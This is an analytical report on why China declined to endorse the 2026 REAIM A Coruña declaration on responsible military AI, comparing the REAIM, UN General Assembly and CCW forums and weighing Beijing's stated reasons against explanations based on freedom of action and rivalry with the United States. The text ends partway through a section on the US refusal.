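# China's refusal to endorse the 2026 REAIM declaration and its record on military AI governance

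## The A Coruña summit and the forums where states discuss military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are international conferences where governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in 2023. Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. It ended with a non-binding declaration, the *Pathways to Action*, also known as the A Coruña Declaration. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it on the closing day, and that China and the United States did not (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

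A state that endorses a document of this kind declares political support for it. The declaration is not a treaty, though press reports often say that states "signed" it.

China took part in the summit, with a delegation led by Li Chijiang, a deputy director-general in the foreign ministry's arms control department. According to the ministry's summary, as reported in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li presented what Beijing calls its people-centred approach, a set of principles on military AI that includes human control of weapons. China then declined to endorse the summit's non-binding declaration on responsible use.

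### What military AI covers, and why it worries governments

Military AI means any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. Spain's chief of defence staff, Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, told the summit that AI applies to logistics, maintenance and simulation as well as to combat, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), an article in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, *Revista Española de Defensa*. Decision-support systems sift sensor data and intelligence and suggest a course of action, which may include a target, to an officer who decides. Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) can select and attack targets without further human action. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that the UN's guidance describes LAWS in much the same way. States dispute the exact definition, which has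 significant consequences.

Armed forces already use AI systems. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German technology site heise, names several from an expert commission's long list, including Maven Smart, which NATO uses and the American company Palantir makes, a Chinese language model named ChatBIT, and Israel's Harpy, an autonomous munition. Weapons that find and strike targets entirely on their own seem to be rare so far. Activists say that armed drones have done so in a few conflict zones but that no widespread rollout has followed, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

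One worry is that a system trained on skewed data may misinterpret its inputs. The Dutch government warns in *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (Netherlands and You) that such bias, together with weak human oversight, could lead to unnecessary destruction and suffering. An adversary can also cause errors on purpose. Ermert reported that a representative of Spain's National Cryptologic Centre described at A Coruña how someone might "poison" a data set so that it yields false intelligence. Errors matter more when two armed states face each other, because a commander who trusts a wrong assessment of the other side's intentions may order a strike that the other side takes for the start of a war. The faster both sides' systems work, the less time anyone has to notice the mistake. Diplomats refer to these dangers as miscalculation and unintended escalation.

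Military AI can also make it hard to hold anyone responsible for harm to civilians, a problem diplomats call an accountability gap. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, obliges the parties to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. Those duties fall on states and people. Suppose an officer approves a target because software recommended it, and the target turns out to be a wedding. The officer can blame the software, its developer can blame the officer, and a court may struggle to hold either to account.

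The usual answer is human control, meaning that people should decide on the use of force and be able to stop it. Governments differ on how much control they mean and at what stage. At the summit, López Calderón called the "human in the loop", a person who takes part in each decision to use force, a non-negotiable legal and moral requirement for Spain's forces. Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, said that the rule that a human must trigger the weapon was outdated and no longer held even for conventional weapons. He wanted clear responsibility along the whole chain of command instead. Spain and the Netherlands both endorsed the declaration. We can therefore conclude little from a government's support for human control, including China's, until we know which version it means.

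Governments also have a reason to hold back even when they share these worries. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described it to Waldersee as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from mutual restraint but each party fears being the only one to exercise it. He said Russia and China were moving fast, and he took this as a reason both to develop AI quickly and to keep working on its responsible use.

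### How a REAIM summit works

The first summit took place in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023 and drew about 2,000 people. Fifty-seven states agreed on its outcome document, the Call to Action, according to *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* in the law and security journal Just Security. The Dutch government wanted to raise political awareness before moving towards international agreements. South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts, according to The Korea Times (2024). It produced the Blueprint for Action. Organisers had planned the third summit for the second half of 2025, but it took place in February 2026.

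China endorsed the Call to Action from the first summit but declined the Blueprint from the second, while the United States endorsed both. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives this record. The Reuters report doesn't distinguish between the two summits, which gives the impression that China endorsed neither document.

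Attendance is by invitation. Spain invited ministerial delegations from 160 countries through their foreign and defence ministries, and expected companies, think tanks and civil society groups from those countries to come as well, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *FAQS*. Anyone in these groups could propose a session until mid-December. Defence contractors showed their products in an exhibition hall. About 1,500 people registered, and the ministry's closing statement, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), gives more than 80 delegations "from countries and international organisations". The figure of 85 states may therefore include a few delegations that did not represent states.

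Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, written just before the meeting, describes the plan for the two days. The first day would cover the technical side of responsible AI, its military applications, and its governance. On the second day, ministers would settle the final wording of the outcome document in a separate session while everyone else attended further panels, and the summit would close with an announcement of which states had endorsed the document. Bad weather disrupted part of this plan. Spain's foreign minister never reached A Coruña, its defence minister missed the opening, and Alberto Ucelay, a senior foreign ministry official, led the closing ceremony.

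Much of the thinking behind the declaration came from outside that session. The Dutch government had given an expert body, the Global Commission on REAIM, two years to turn the summits' principles into practical guidance, and the commission reported in September 2025. According to RSIS, the declaration includes two of the commission's five core recommendations. The three that states left out would have required a new treaty or new standing arrangements between countries, which suggests that the governments attending were unwilling to go that far.

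Each government decides whether to endorse the finished document. There is no vote, and the text stands regardless of who declines. In REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), the endorsing states "invite" governments, companies and others to take a series of steps, including confidence-building measures, which are voluntary actions such as sharing policies or arranging visits, meant to reduce suspicion and miscalculation. The invitation covers information-sharing and visits only where they are consistent with national security. None of the 28 paragraphs sets a deadline, requires states to report to one another or creates a body to monitor compliance.

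Endorsing still seems to carry political risk. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies even in a non-binding text. A likely reason is that once a government endorses a standard, its allies, its critics and its own parliament can cite that standard against it.

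### Who endorsed, and whether Russia could have

States can endorse a declaration after a summit closes, so published totals vary by date. The count was 35 on 5 February and, according to RSIS, 40 by 26 February. The latest count, from July 2026, is 45 in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' running list of endorsers, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). That is still well short of the more than 60 countries that endorsed the Blueprint in 2024.

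About two thirds of the 45 endorsers are European. The others include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Kenya and Morocco. France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan are the only endorsers with nuclear weapons. Pakistan endorsed the declaration even though China, its close military partner, refused to.

India, Israel, Brazil and South Africa did not endorse the declaration, nor did China, the United States and Russia. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also did not endorse it, although they belong to both NATO and the European Union and are unlikely to oppose the hosts. Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to join any joint statement. A country's decision not to endorse the declaration therefore does not necessarily mean that it rejects the principles.

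The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the 2023 summit, as Just Security noted in an article on the second summit. South Korea excluded it in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). Russia was absent again from A Coruña, but it is unclear whether Spain had invited it, because the Spanish foreign ministry gave the number of invited countries without naming them. Based on that number, some thirty members of the United Nations received no invitation, which is relevant to any argument about which forum represents all states.

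### Three forums with different rules

REAIM is one of three places where governments discuss these questions, and the other two belong to the United Nations system.

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions in the autumn, and the full Assembly then votes on them, usually in December. No single state can stop a resolution that has majority support. Resolutions on these subjects are only recommendations, but a majority can also start negotiations on a treaty. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, sponsored Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The second called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, which diplomats scheduled for June 2026. RSIS describes these resolutions as a way of taking ideas from the summits to a wider group of states. Ucelay made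 a similar point at the close in A Coruña when he urged that the summit's conclusions go into the UN's debates, which suggests that the hosts, at least, do not see REAIM as a competitor to the UN.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon through five separate protocols. A new protocol would be legally binding on the states that accept it, unlike a REAIM declaration or an Assembly resolution. The CCW talks are narrower in scope, covering autonomous weapons, whereas REAIM and the Assembly's resolutions on military AI cover everything from logistics to targeting. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the drafting, and its chair keeps a "rolling text", a draft of possible rules that the chair revises after each round of talks. The parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto.

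The CCW's review conference in November 2026 showed what such a veto can do. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. JURIST reported that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces the wording through the last two days. He writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for such a treaty, so his judgement of the outcome is partisan, but his account of the drafts is the most detailed available. By Thursday evening, the operative parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark disputed language. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present could explain. Overnight it became an "instrument" with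 binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

The conference agreed that the experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Just Security had predicted in February that a weak mandate would bring loud calls to pursue a treaty through the General Assembly instead, where Russia would have a vote but no veto.

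The rules of each forum affect how much we can infer from a government's behaviour there. At REAIM, a government can decline to endorse a declaration without blocking it or giving a reason. In the Assembly, votes are recorded and many governments explain theirs, but a yes vote commits them to little because the resolution is not binding. In the CCW, a state can block a proposal it dislikes, but it can also stay quiet and let another state object, so silence there is poor evidence of agreement. A state's position is clearer from its behaviour across all three forums than in any one.

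### The question

China's record across these forums appears inconsistent. It endorsed the 2023 REAIM document but declined to endorse those of 2024 and 2026. In December 2025, two months before the A Coruña summit, it voted for a General Assembly resolution sponsored by REAIM's founders.

Beijing says it shares the principles but wants the rules made at the United Nations, where every state has a seat. Critics say China calls for restraint abroad while avoiding limits on "intelligentization", its military's term for modernising its forces around AI. Others attribute the refusal mainly to rivalry with the United States, arguing that China will not accept even a political limit on its forces unless Washington accepts it too.

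## Beijing's own case: shared principles, with rules made at the United Nations

The foreign ministry's summary of Li Chijiang's speech at A Coruña, which Geopolitechps published in English, sets out Beijing's position without criticising the declaration. Li said that countries should "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage" and protect the strategic balance. He said that weapon systems should always remain under human control and be used in line with international humanitarian law. He also called on governments to manage military AI by tier and category, build standards on broad consensus, and support the UN in "playing its due role". "Due role" is a modest phrase, and Li left open what the UN should do.

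He called intelligentization a major trend in armed forces worldwide and said China would continue with it, while staying out of any arms race and keeping its policy transparent. He did not ask anyone to stop developing military AI.

### What the five principles would require

Li's speech followed a list of five principles that China had sent to the UN Secretary-General in April 2025. The General Assembly had asked states for their views on military AI in a resolution sponsored by REAIM's founders. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied with *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). The five principles are prudence and responsibility, a people-centred approach, "AI for good", agile governance, and multilateralism. China also uses "people-centred approach" as a name for the whole set.

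Prudence means that states, especially major powers, should not seek absolute military advantage through AI or harm the legitimate security interests of others. They may still strengthen their "legitimate defense capabilities". China doesn't define an absolute advantage, but it probably means a lead so large that other states could no longer defend themselves. Such a rule would constrain the leading country most, and a country that is catching up could accept it without changing its plans. In its 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office accuses "a certain country" of seeking absolute strategic superiority, and the context makes clear that it means the United States.

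The people-centred approach would oblige a state to keep humans responsible for what its weapons do and to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control. In 2021, China specified that states should try to ensure that people can suspend a weapon at any time, that someone is held accountable and that operators are trained. An air-defence system that fires by itself could meet that standard if an operator can switch it off and an identifiable person answers for the result. The principle does not require a person to approve each strike, so it is weaker than the "human in the loop" requirement that Spain's chief of defence staff called non-negotiable. Its strictness also depends on which weapons count as relevant, and China defines autonomous weapons unusually narrowly.

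Most of "AI for good" is existing law, although it sounds the vaguest of the five principles. The principle is that armed forces should use AI in ways that help maintain peace, comply with international humanitarian law and reduce unintended casualties. The last two are already legal duties for states. The requirement to help maintain peace would be new, but almost impossible to apply, since nearly every government describes its own forces as defensive.

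Under agile governance, a defence ministry would assess risks before fielding a system, train its personnel and try to stop the technology spreading to dangerous users, without holding back innovation. China proposes a testing system based on levels of risk. Software that schedules lorry repairs might need only a light check, while software that proposes targets would need long trials. China has not said what the levels should be, and it wants each country to write its own laws according to its "national conditions". Two armies could therefore put the same weapon at different levels and both claim to comply.

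The principle of multilateralism concerns procedure and bears most directly on A Coruña. Under it, states should support the UN, welcome "inclusive platforms for discussion by all parties" and work towards a framework with broad participation and consensus. The English version is slightly looser than the Chinese one, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, which uses *pubian canyu*, a phrase closer to "universal" participation. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, also called for "universal participation" at the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva on 15 June 2026, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

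The difference matters because a meeting of 85 delegations has broad but not universal participation. On the stricter reading, China can discuss military AI at a REAIM summit and still hold that the resulting text has no standing as international rules. This is the most coherent way to explain why China attended but refused to endorse the declaration, but it is an inference, because no Chinese official seems to have made the argument about REAIM in public.

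### A position older than the summits

China held most of these views before REAIM existed, so it did not invent them to justify declining the 2026 declaration. On 13 December 2021, its disarmament ambassador at the time, Li Song, presented a position paper to the previous review conference of the CCW. Xinhua (2021) reported that he called it China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind under that convention. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) already warns against absolute military advantage, demands human control, and calls for tiered regulation and norms that rest on broad consensus.

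The 2021 paper was also more demanding in places than what followed. The ministry asked states to restrain themselves in research and development, to restrict the military use of AI data and to avoid the "premature use" of technologies that could have serious consequences. The five principles of 2025 include none of these requests, nor the ability to suspend a weapon at any time. China hasn't withdrawn the requests, and it cited the 2021 paper in its 2025 submission.

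President Xi Jinping announced the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) in October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative deals mainly with civilian AI, and its only sentence on armed forces asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. It matters for military AI because of its claims about who should govern the technology. China asked for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries", opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others' development of AI, and supported UN discussions on creating an international institution. China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General within days, as recorded in its Permanent Representative's *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

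By September 2024 the ministry had settled on the five principles. Its spokesperson Mao Ning listed them after the Seoul summit and said other parties had received them well, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). The newspaper, part of the Communist Party's press, complained that foreign media had "hyped" China's decision not to back the Blueprint, but gave no reason for the decision.

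China's State Council Information Office published its white paper on arms control, which includes a section on military AI, on 27 November 2025, ten weeks before the A Coruña summit. The Office repeated the demand for human control, saying this was meant to prevent "unauthorized actions", and wrote that people rather than weapons should decide the outcome of a war. In the paper's introduction to outer space, cyberspace and AI, it gave the UN a "pivotal role", a stronger phrase than Li would use in Spain. It also wrote that the "discriminatory and exclusive" rules, standards and codes of conduct of certain blocs "cannot replace universally accepted international norms", and that nobody should use them as an excuse for sanctions.

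That passage is the closest thing to an official objection to texts such as the A Coruña Declaration. But it covers three fields and does not name REAIM, so Beijing may have had American export controls and military alliances in mind as much as any AI summit.

Chinese officials kept to the same position after the summit. On 23 February 2026, less than three weeks after China declined the declaration, Shen addressed the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, and called for an international governance framework for military AI (*Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*, 2026). He blamed the weakness of such bodies on countries that prefer confrontation between blocs. In March, defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin said that human primacy must prevail in military AI. He was answering a question about American pressure on technology companies to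 allow unrestricted military use of their AI, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

### Did China give a reason?

The Chinese government seems never to have given an official reason for not endorsing the declaration. The foreign ministry's summary of Li's speech contains none. Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian took questions at the regular briefings on 4, 5, 6 and 11 February 2026, but according to the ministry's transcripts, no reporter asked about REAIM and he did not bring it up. The ministry's English list of its arms control department's activities did not include the summit, even after the list had been updated to 3 March.

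Beijing was much more direct about nuclear arms control. On 5 February, the day the summit closed, a Japanese reporter asked Lin about American calls for China to take part. He replied that China would not join disarmament negotiations for the time being because its nuclear strength was nowhere near that of the United States or Russia. The reasoning was that a weaker power should not have to accept limits alongside stronger ones. Lin could easily have applied it to AI, but did not.

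The most detailed Chinese explanation of the refusal comes from Jin Liang, a journalist at Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Beijing committee. Given his employer, he is unlikely to contradict the government, but he does not speak for it. According to Geopolitechs' account of his article, Jin argues that principles such as "responsible use" are vague and that some provisions may carry an ideological bias. He says the declaration has no mechanism to offset the advantages of countries that adopted the technology early, so it could entrench Western dominance and limit the options of developing countries. He adds that China is catching up quickly and needs room to develop and deploy its own systems. He also argues that rules on military AI are very hard to verify, and that both China and the United States saw little value in a non-binding text.

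These reasons are hard to reconcile with each other and with China's own positions. If the declaration is too weak to bind anyone, it can hardly stop China from deploying what it likes. Rules made at the UN, which China says it wants, would be just as hard to verify. The complaint about the word "responsible" is also awkward, because China's own first principle asks states to be "prudent and responsible".

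Jin's argument is partly defensible if we consider who interprets the vague words. A loose standard may not restrict a country's forces directly, but other governments can still accuse the country of breaking it. If those governments wrote the text and have more practice in applying it, they can make the accusation more convincing. The vagueness is then a reason to distrust the rules, and the complaint about early movers becomes the main argument.

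### Why a latecomer may distrust the rules

Suppose one country has used AI in targeting for ten years. It has records of what went wrong, ranges for testing new versions and lawyers who understand the software. It turns this experience into a set of procedures, and its diplomats propose that every responsible state should have similar ones. The first country gives up nothing, because it already does what the rule requires. A second country, which started later, must either publish procedures it has not yet worked out or look irresponsible. Its rivals might cite the gap when they refuse to sell it advanced chips.

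In *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a Chinese-language report for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Zhu and Su (2023) made a similar argument about the first REAIM summit. They saw discussion there moving from limits on equipment towards norms of behaviour, and suggested two possible reasons: technologically strong countries wanted to secure their lead before agreeing to limits on the weapons themselves, and whoever builds up the language and technical apparatus of "responsible AI" early can go on to dominate the rules.

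Their main example concerns transparency. During the Hague summit, a senior Pentagon official told the website Defense One that neither China nor Russia had publicly described how they ensure their military AI is safe and reliable. Zhu and Su answered that the United States had more technology, management experience and practical use, and so naturally wrote policies sooner than other countries, including its allies. In their view, the official was presenting this head start as a difference in good faith. They have a point, though a late start better explains why a country's procedures are less developed than why they are unpublished.

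Zhu and Su also gave a history of what they regard as Western rule-making. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles for AI, and an American official, Michael Kratsios, welcomed them as reflecting the values of "like-minded" democracies. The G20, which includes China, then adopted the principles. Zhu and Su concluded that Washington had put its own values into a text that China joined without having shaped. China later stayed out of a US-led declaration on military AI, which 45 countries had joined by November 2023, as Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*.

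The fairness argument applies only partly to China, which Li himself described at A Coruña as a major AI power. Zhu and Su wrote that only large powers can develop, build and deploy advanced military AI on a large scale, and that smaller countries have less data and less capacity even to evaluate what they buy. By this account, China is behind the United States but far ahead of almost everyone else. The states with the strongest claim to be disadvantaged also wanted something quite different from room to catch up. Zhu and Su noted that ten technologically weaker countries, including Argentina, proposed prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons in July 2022. The fairness argument therefore gives China a good reason to distrust rules written in Washington, but a much weaker basis for speaking on behalf of developing countries.

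### The summit was open to China

The obvious objection to Beijing's case is that Washington did not write the A Coruña Declaration. Middle powers founded REAIM and hosted all three summits, and the United States also declined to endorse the latest text. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had presented American policy at The Hague, wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that middle powers appear to face a choice between leading the conversation and going without guardrails.

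Li spoke at the summit, and Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that published Zhu and Su's report, sat on a panel about confidence-building measures with a retired Indian general and an American researcher. She used China's principles and policy positions to explain its perspective on managing risk, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026). If Beijing thought the wording vague or biased, it had people there who could say so, although it is unclear whether they proposed any changes.

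The best reply is that attending a conference doesn't give a government an equal say in its outcome. The hosts choose the guests, and a government that dislikes the final text can only decline it, whereas in the General Assembly it could propose an amendment and force a vote. REAIM's founders are middle powers, but both are also military allies of the United States. Sources outside China also support the distinction between the forums. Just Security called the General Assembly's process on military AI "more formal and inclusive (from a State perspective)" than REAIM, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs described its own summit as a place to "exchange views".

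This is a respectable argument for making binding rules at the UN, but a less convincing reason to refuse a voluntary declaration. Endorsing the text would not have stopped China from pursuing a universal agreement, and the summit's founders were themselves pursuing one in the General Assembly. China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW calls that convention the most appropriate place to discuss lethal autonomous weapons and asks for the equal participation of all states and respect for consensus. Consensus protects weak states from rules that others impose, but it also gives China an advantage that has little to do with fairness, because it lets a strong state block rules it does not want.

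Nor did the guest list keep China from endorsing the Call to Action in 2023, although Russia was not on it.

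## Two rival explanations: freedom of action and competition with the United States

Beijing's argument is about who writes the rules, while the critics' explanation and the one based on rivalry with the United States start from military power. Both explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about which texts China will support and when.

### The critics' argument

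Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, gives the most careful version of the critics' argument in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). The institute belongs to the US Military Academy at West Point, but Mako writes in his own name, and his subject is the CCW talks on autonomous weapons rather than REAIM. He argues that China has found a comfortable, low-risk position. Its delegates insist that weapons must always remain under human control. They also support a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe", meaning once states agree on definitions and scope. The CCW works by consensus, so China can help delay that agreement. China would also ban only weapons that meet all five of its conditions, and few weapons that an army would want to field are likely to do so.

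China's proposed ban would not cover a drone boat that picks out and attacks ships by itself if an officer watching a screen could call it off. Chinese officials could say that the boat was under human control. Mako worries that such systems may still fail to tell civilians from combatants and that they widen the accountability gap. Outsiders would also struggle to check such systems. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined, obliges states to review whether new weapons are lawful, but Mako writes that China reveals very little about its reviews.

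This argument explains China's refusal at A Coruña better if the concern was scrutiny rather than restrictions. The declaration was non-binding, so it could not have stopped the Chinese navy from buying the boat. But endorsing its call for testing and legal review would have invited questions about how China tested the boat and who reviewed it. A government that does not want to answer such questions has a reason not to endorse the declaration, even if it already does everything the text recommends.

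Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, told Fox News (2024) after the Seoul summit that Beijing sees such efforts as ways to "constrain and limit China's ability to use AI to enhance its military edge". He also said that China is wary of any agreement it did not help to design. That is close to Beijing's own complaint and does not imply that China has anything to hide. His suggestion that China generally opposes multilateral agreements is too broad, since China had endorsed the Call to Action nineteen months earlier. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote more cautiously that China had opted out in Seoul "likely for strategic reasons".

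The suspicion that China wants to preserve its freedom of action predates the REAIM summits. In 2018 a commentary in Lawfare, an American law and security publication, described China's diplomacy on autonomous weapons as strategically ambiguous, with an apparent preference for keeping its options open. China had supported a binding protocol on these weapons in December 2016. Its next position paper, in April 2018, no longer did, although its delegation called for a ban a few days later. A Chinese writer, Jin Liang of Beijing Daily, has also attributed this motive to Beijing, writing approvingly that China needs room to develop and deploy its own systems.

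### What we should see if the critics are right

If the critics are right, China should support texts vague enough to allow whatever its forces plan to do, resist texts that name particular practices, and define forbidden weapons narrowly.

The history of REAIM seems to fit the freedom-of-action explanation. China endorsed the document from the first summit but declined the next two. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in Seoul that the first summit had been "more about creating shared understanding" and that states were now moving towards action. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) describes the third summit as meant to go further, with "concrete, practical, and realistic steps" to put agreed principles into effect.

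However, a summit's ambitions can be more specific than the text it produces. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who are sympathetic to REAIM, wrote that its outcome documents typically contain "common-sense commitments", such as using AI in line with international humanitarian law. China says it already accepts that commitment. The critics' prediction therefore depends on what the documents require. Without checking, we could explain any decision by calling the texts China endorses vague and the texts it declines specific.

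China's preference for narrow definitions is weaker evidence against it because other powers share that preference. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe a dispute in the 2025 CCW talks over the word "lethal". Most states wanted to delete it from the description of autonomous weapons, partly because weapons that injure people or destroy property without killing anyone might otherwise escape the rules. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it because, they argued, it is in the expert group's title and mandate. The chapter attributes such disagreements to states' vested interests in which weapons future rules would cover. Mako also compares China's secrecy with that of other major powers.

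A wish for freedom of action does not by itself explain a refusal to endorse, because France and the United Kingdom were evidently protective of their most important weapons and still found the A Coruña Declaration harmless. Both voted in December 2025 against a General Assembly resolution on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, according to a January commentary from RSIS (2026), while China abstained. Two months later both endorsed the declaration, which left out the Global Commission's proposal for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

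The critics need to explain why China did not endorse the declaration when Britain and France did. One possible explanation, which helps the critics, is that Britain and France are more used to public questions about their weapons, so endorsing exposes them to less new scrutiny. Another, which does not help the critics, is that the two countries wanted to support the hosts, who are their allies.

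### The prisoner's dilemma

The rivalry explanation is not specific to China, because any two rivals could face the prisoner's dilemma that Brekelmans described to Waldersee.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to restrain their military AI, for example by keeping all targeting software out of service until it has passed two years of tests. Neither can enforce the other's promises, and each must choose without knowing what the other will do. The table gives illustrative payoffs, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, and only their order matters.

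| | B restrains itself | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A goes ahead | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by going ahead, because its forces would then have faster systems than B's. If B goes ahead, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by going ahead. A therefore does better by going ahead whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both go ahead and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This can happen even if neither state is aggressive or misjudges the other.

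The usual solution is to change the payoffs. If A could detect cheating early and respond before B gained much from it, going ahead in secret would no longer be worth 4 to B. Inspectors have been able to detect cheating with missiles because they can count them. Software is much harder to inspect, because a drone may look the same before and after an update that lets it fire without permission. Jin, who also called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, thinks such rules are very hard to verify.

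The game explains well why there is still no binding limit on military AI. Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told an audience at Tsinghua University in mid-2026 that a global convention was unrealistic in the current climate (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). He suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds defined by scientists, and said he would like the United States and China to discuss it. A moratorium would face the same problem unless each side could tell when the other had crossed a threshold.

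### Why the game fits a voluntary declaration badly

Endorsing the A Coruña Declaration differs from choosing restraint in the table because nobody monitors compliance. China could have endorsed the text and still fielded what it had planned to, so it would have risked little by endorsing first.

A simpler calculation fits better. A government should endorse the declaration if the diplomatic credit it gains outweighs the harm from the criticism and questions that may follow. Its rival's decision matters only if it changes either of these. Some delegations' unease about concrete policies suggests that endorsing even a non-binding text can do some harm, but probably far less than falling behind in an arms race would.

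The US decision could still have had some effect on China's. China attracts most of the criticism when it declines and the United States endorses, but the two share it when both decline, and Reuters put both refusals in the same headline in February 2026. Refusing may therefore have brought Beijing less criticism in A Coruña than in Seoul. This version of the rivalry explanation is more believable because it does not require anyone in Beijing to have feared that a voluntary text would weaken China's forces. But it can only be a small part of the answer, because China had already been willing to refuse without the United States.

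### The problem of 2024

The Seoul summit is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that rivalry explains China's refusal, because China declined to endorse the Blueprint there even though the United States endorsed it. If China were simply waiting for Washington to accept the same political limits, it should have endorsed the Blueprint too.

People often confuse two claims. The first is that China will accept limits if the United States does. This fits 2023 and 2026, when the two powers made the same choice, but not 2024. The second, which follows from the table, is that going ahead is better whatever the rival does. If we treat an endorsement as restraint, this claim fits China's refusals in 2024 and 2026 but not its endorsement in 2023. It also doesn't explain why the United States endorsed the Blueprint while China stayed out.

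China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 at one of the low points in its recent relations with the United States, less than two weeks after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off the coast of South Carolina. Supporters of the rivalry explanation therefore cannot attribute the endorsement to better relations at the time.

Proponents of the competition explanation could also argue that the two powers compete over who writes the rules as well as over weapons. China might then have avoided the 2024 Blueprint because Washington and its allies supported it. China's refusal in 2026 is harder to explain this way, because a text that Washington had refused should have been easier for Beijing to accept. The argument works for both years only if Beijing objects to rules written by American allies even when Washington rejects them, which is hard to distinguish from China's own objection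 to the forum.

### The American refusal

American policy had changed before the A Coruña summit. On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee voted 166 to 5, with five abstentions, to approve the resolution on military AI that REAIM's founders had sponsored. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, but this time it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), a report for the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. The United States also opposed the resolution on AI in nuclear command, which the committee approved by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

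In its *Explanation of vote* on the resolution on military AI, the United States said that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It said the resolution risked centralising control over a critical technology and over American "warfighters", which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It also called itself the "gold standard" for the use of AI and pointed out that its military had been the first to publish a policy on autonomy in weapons.

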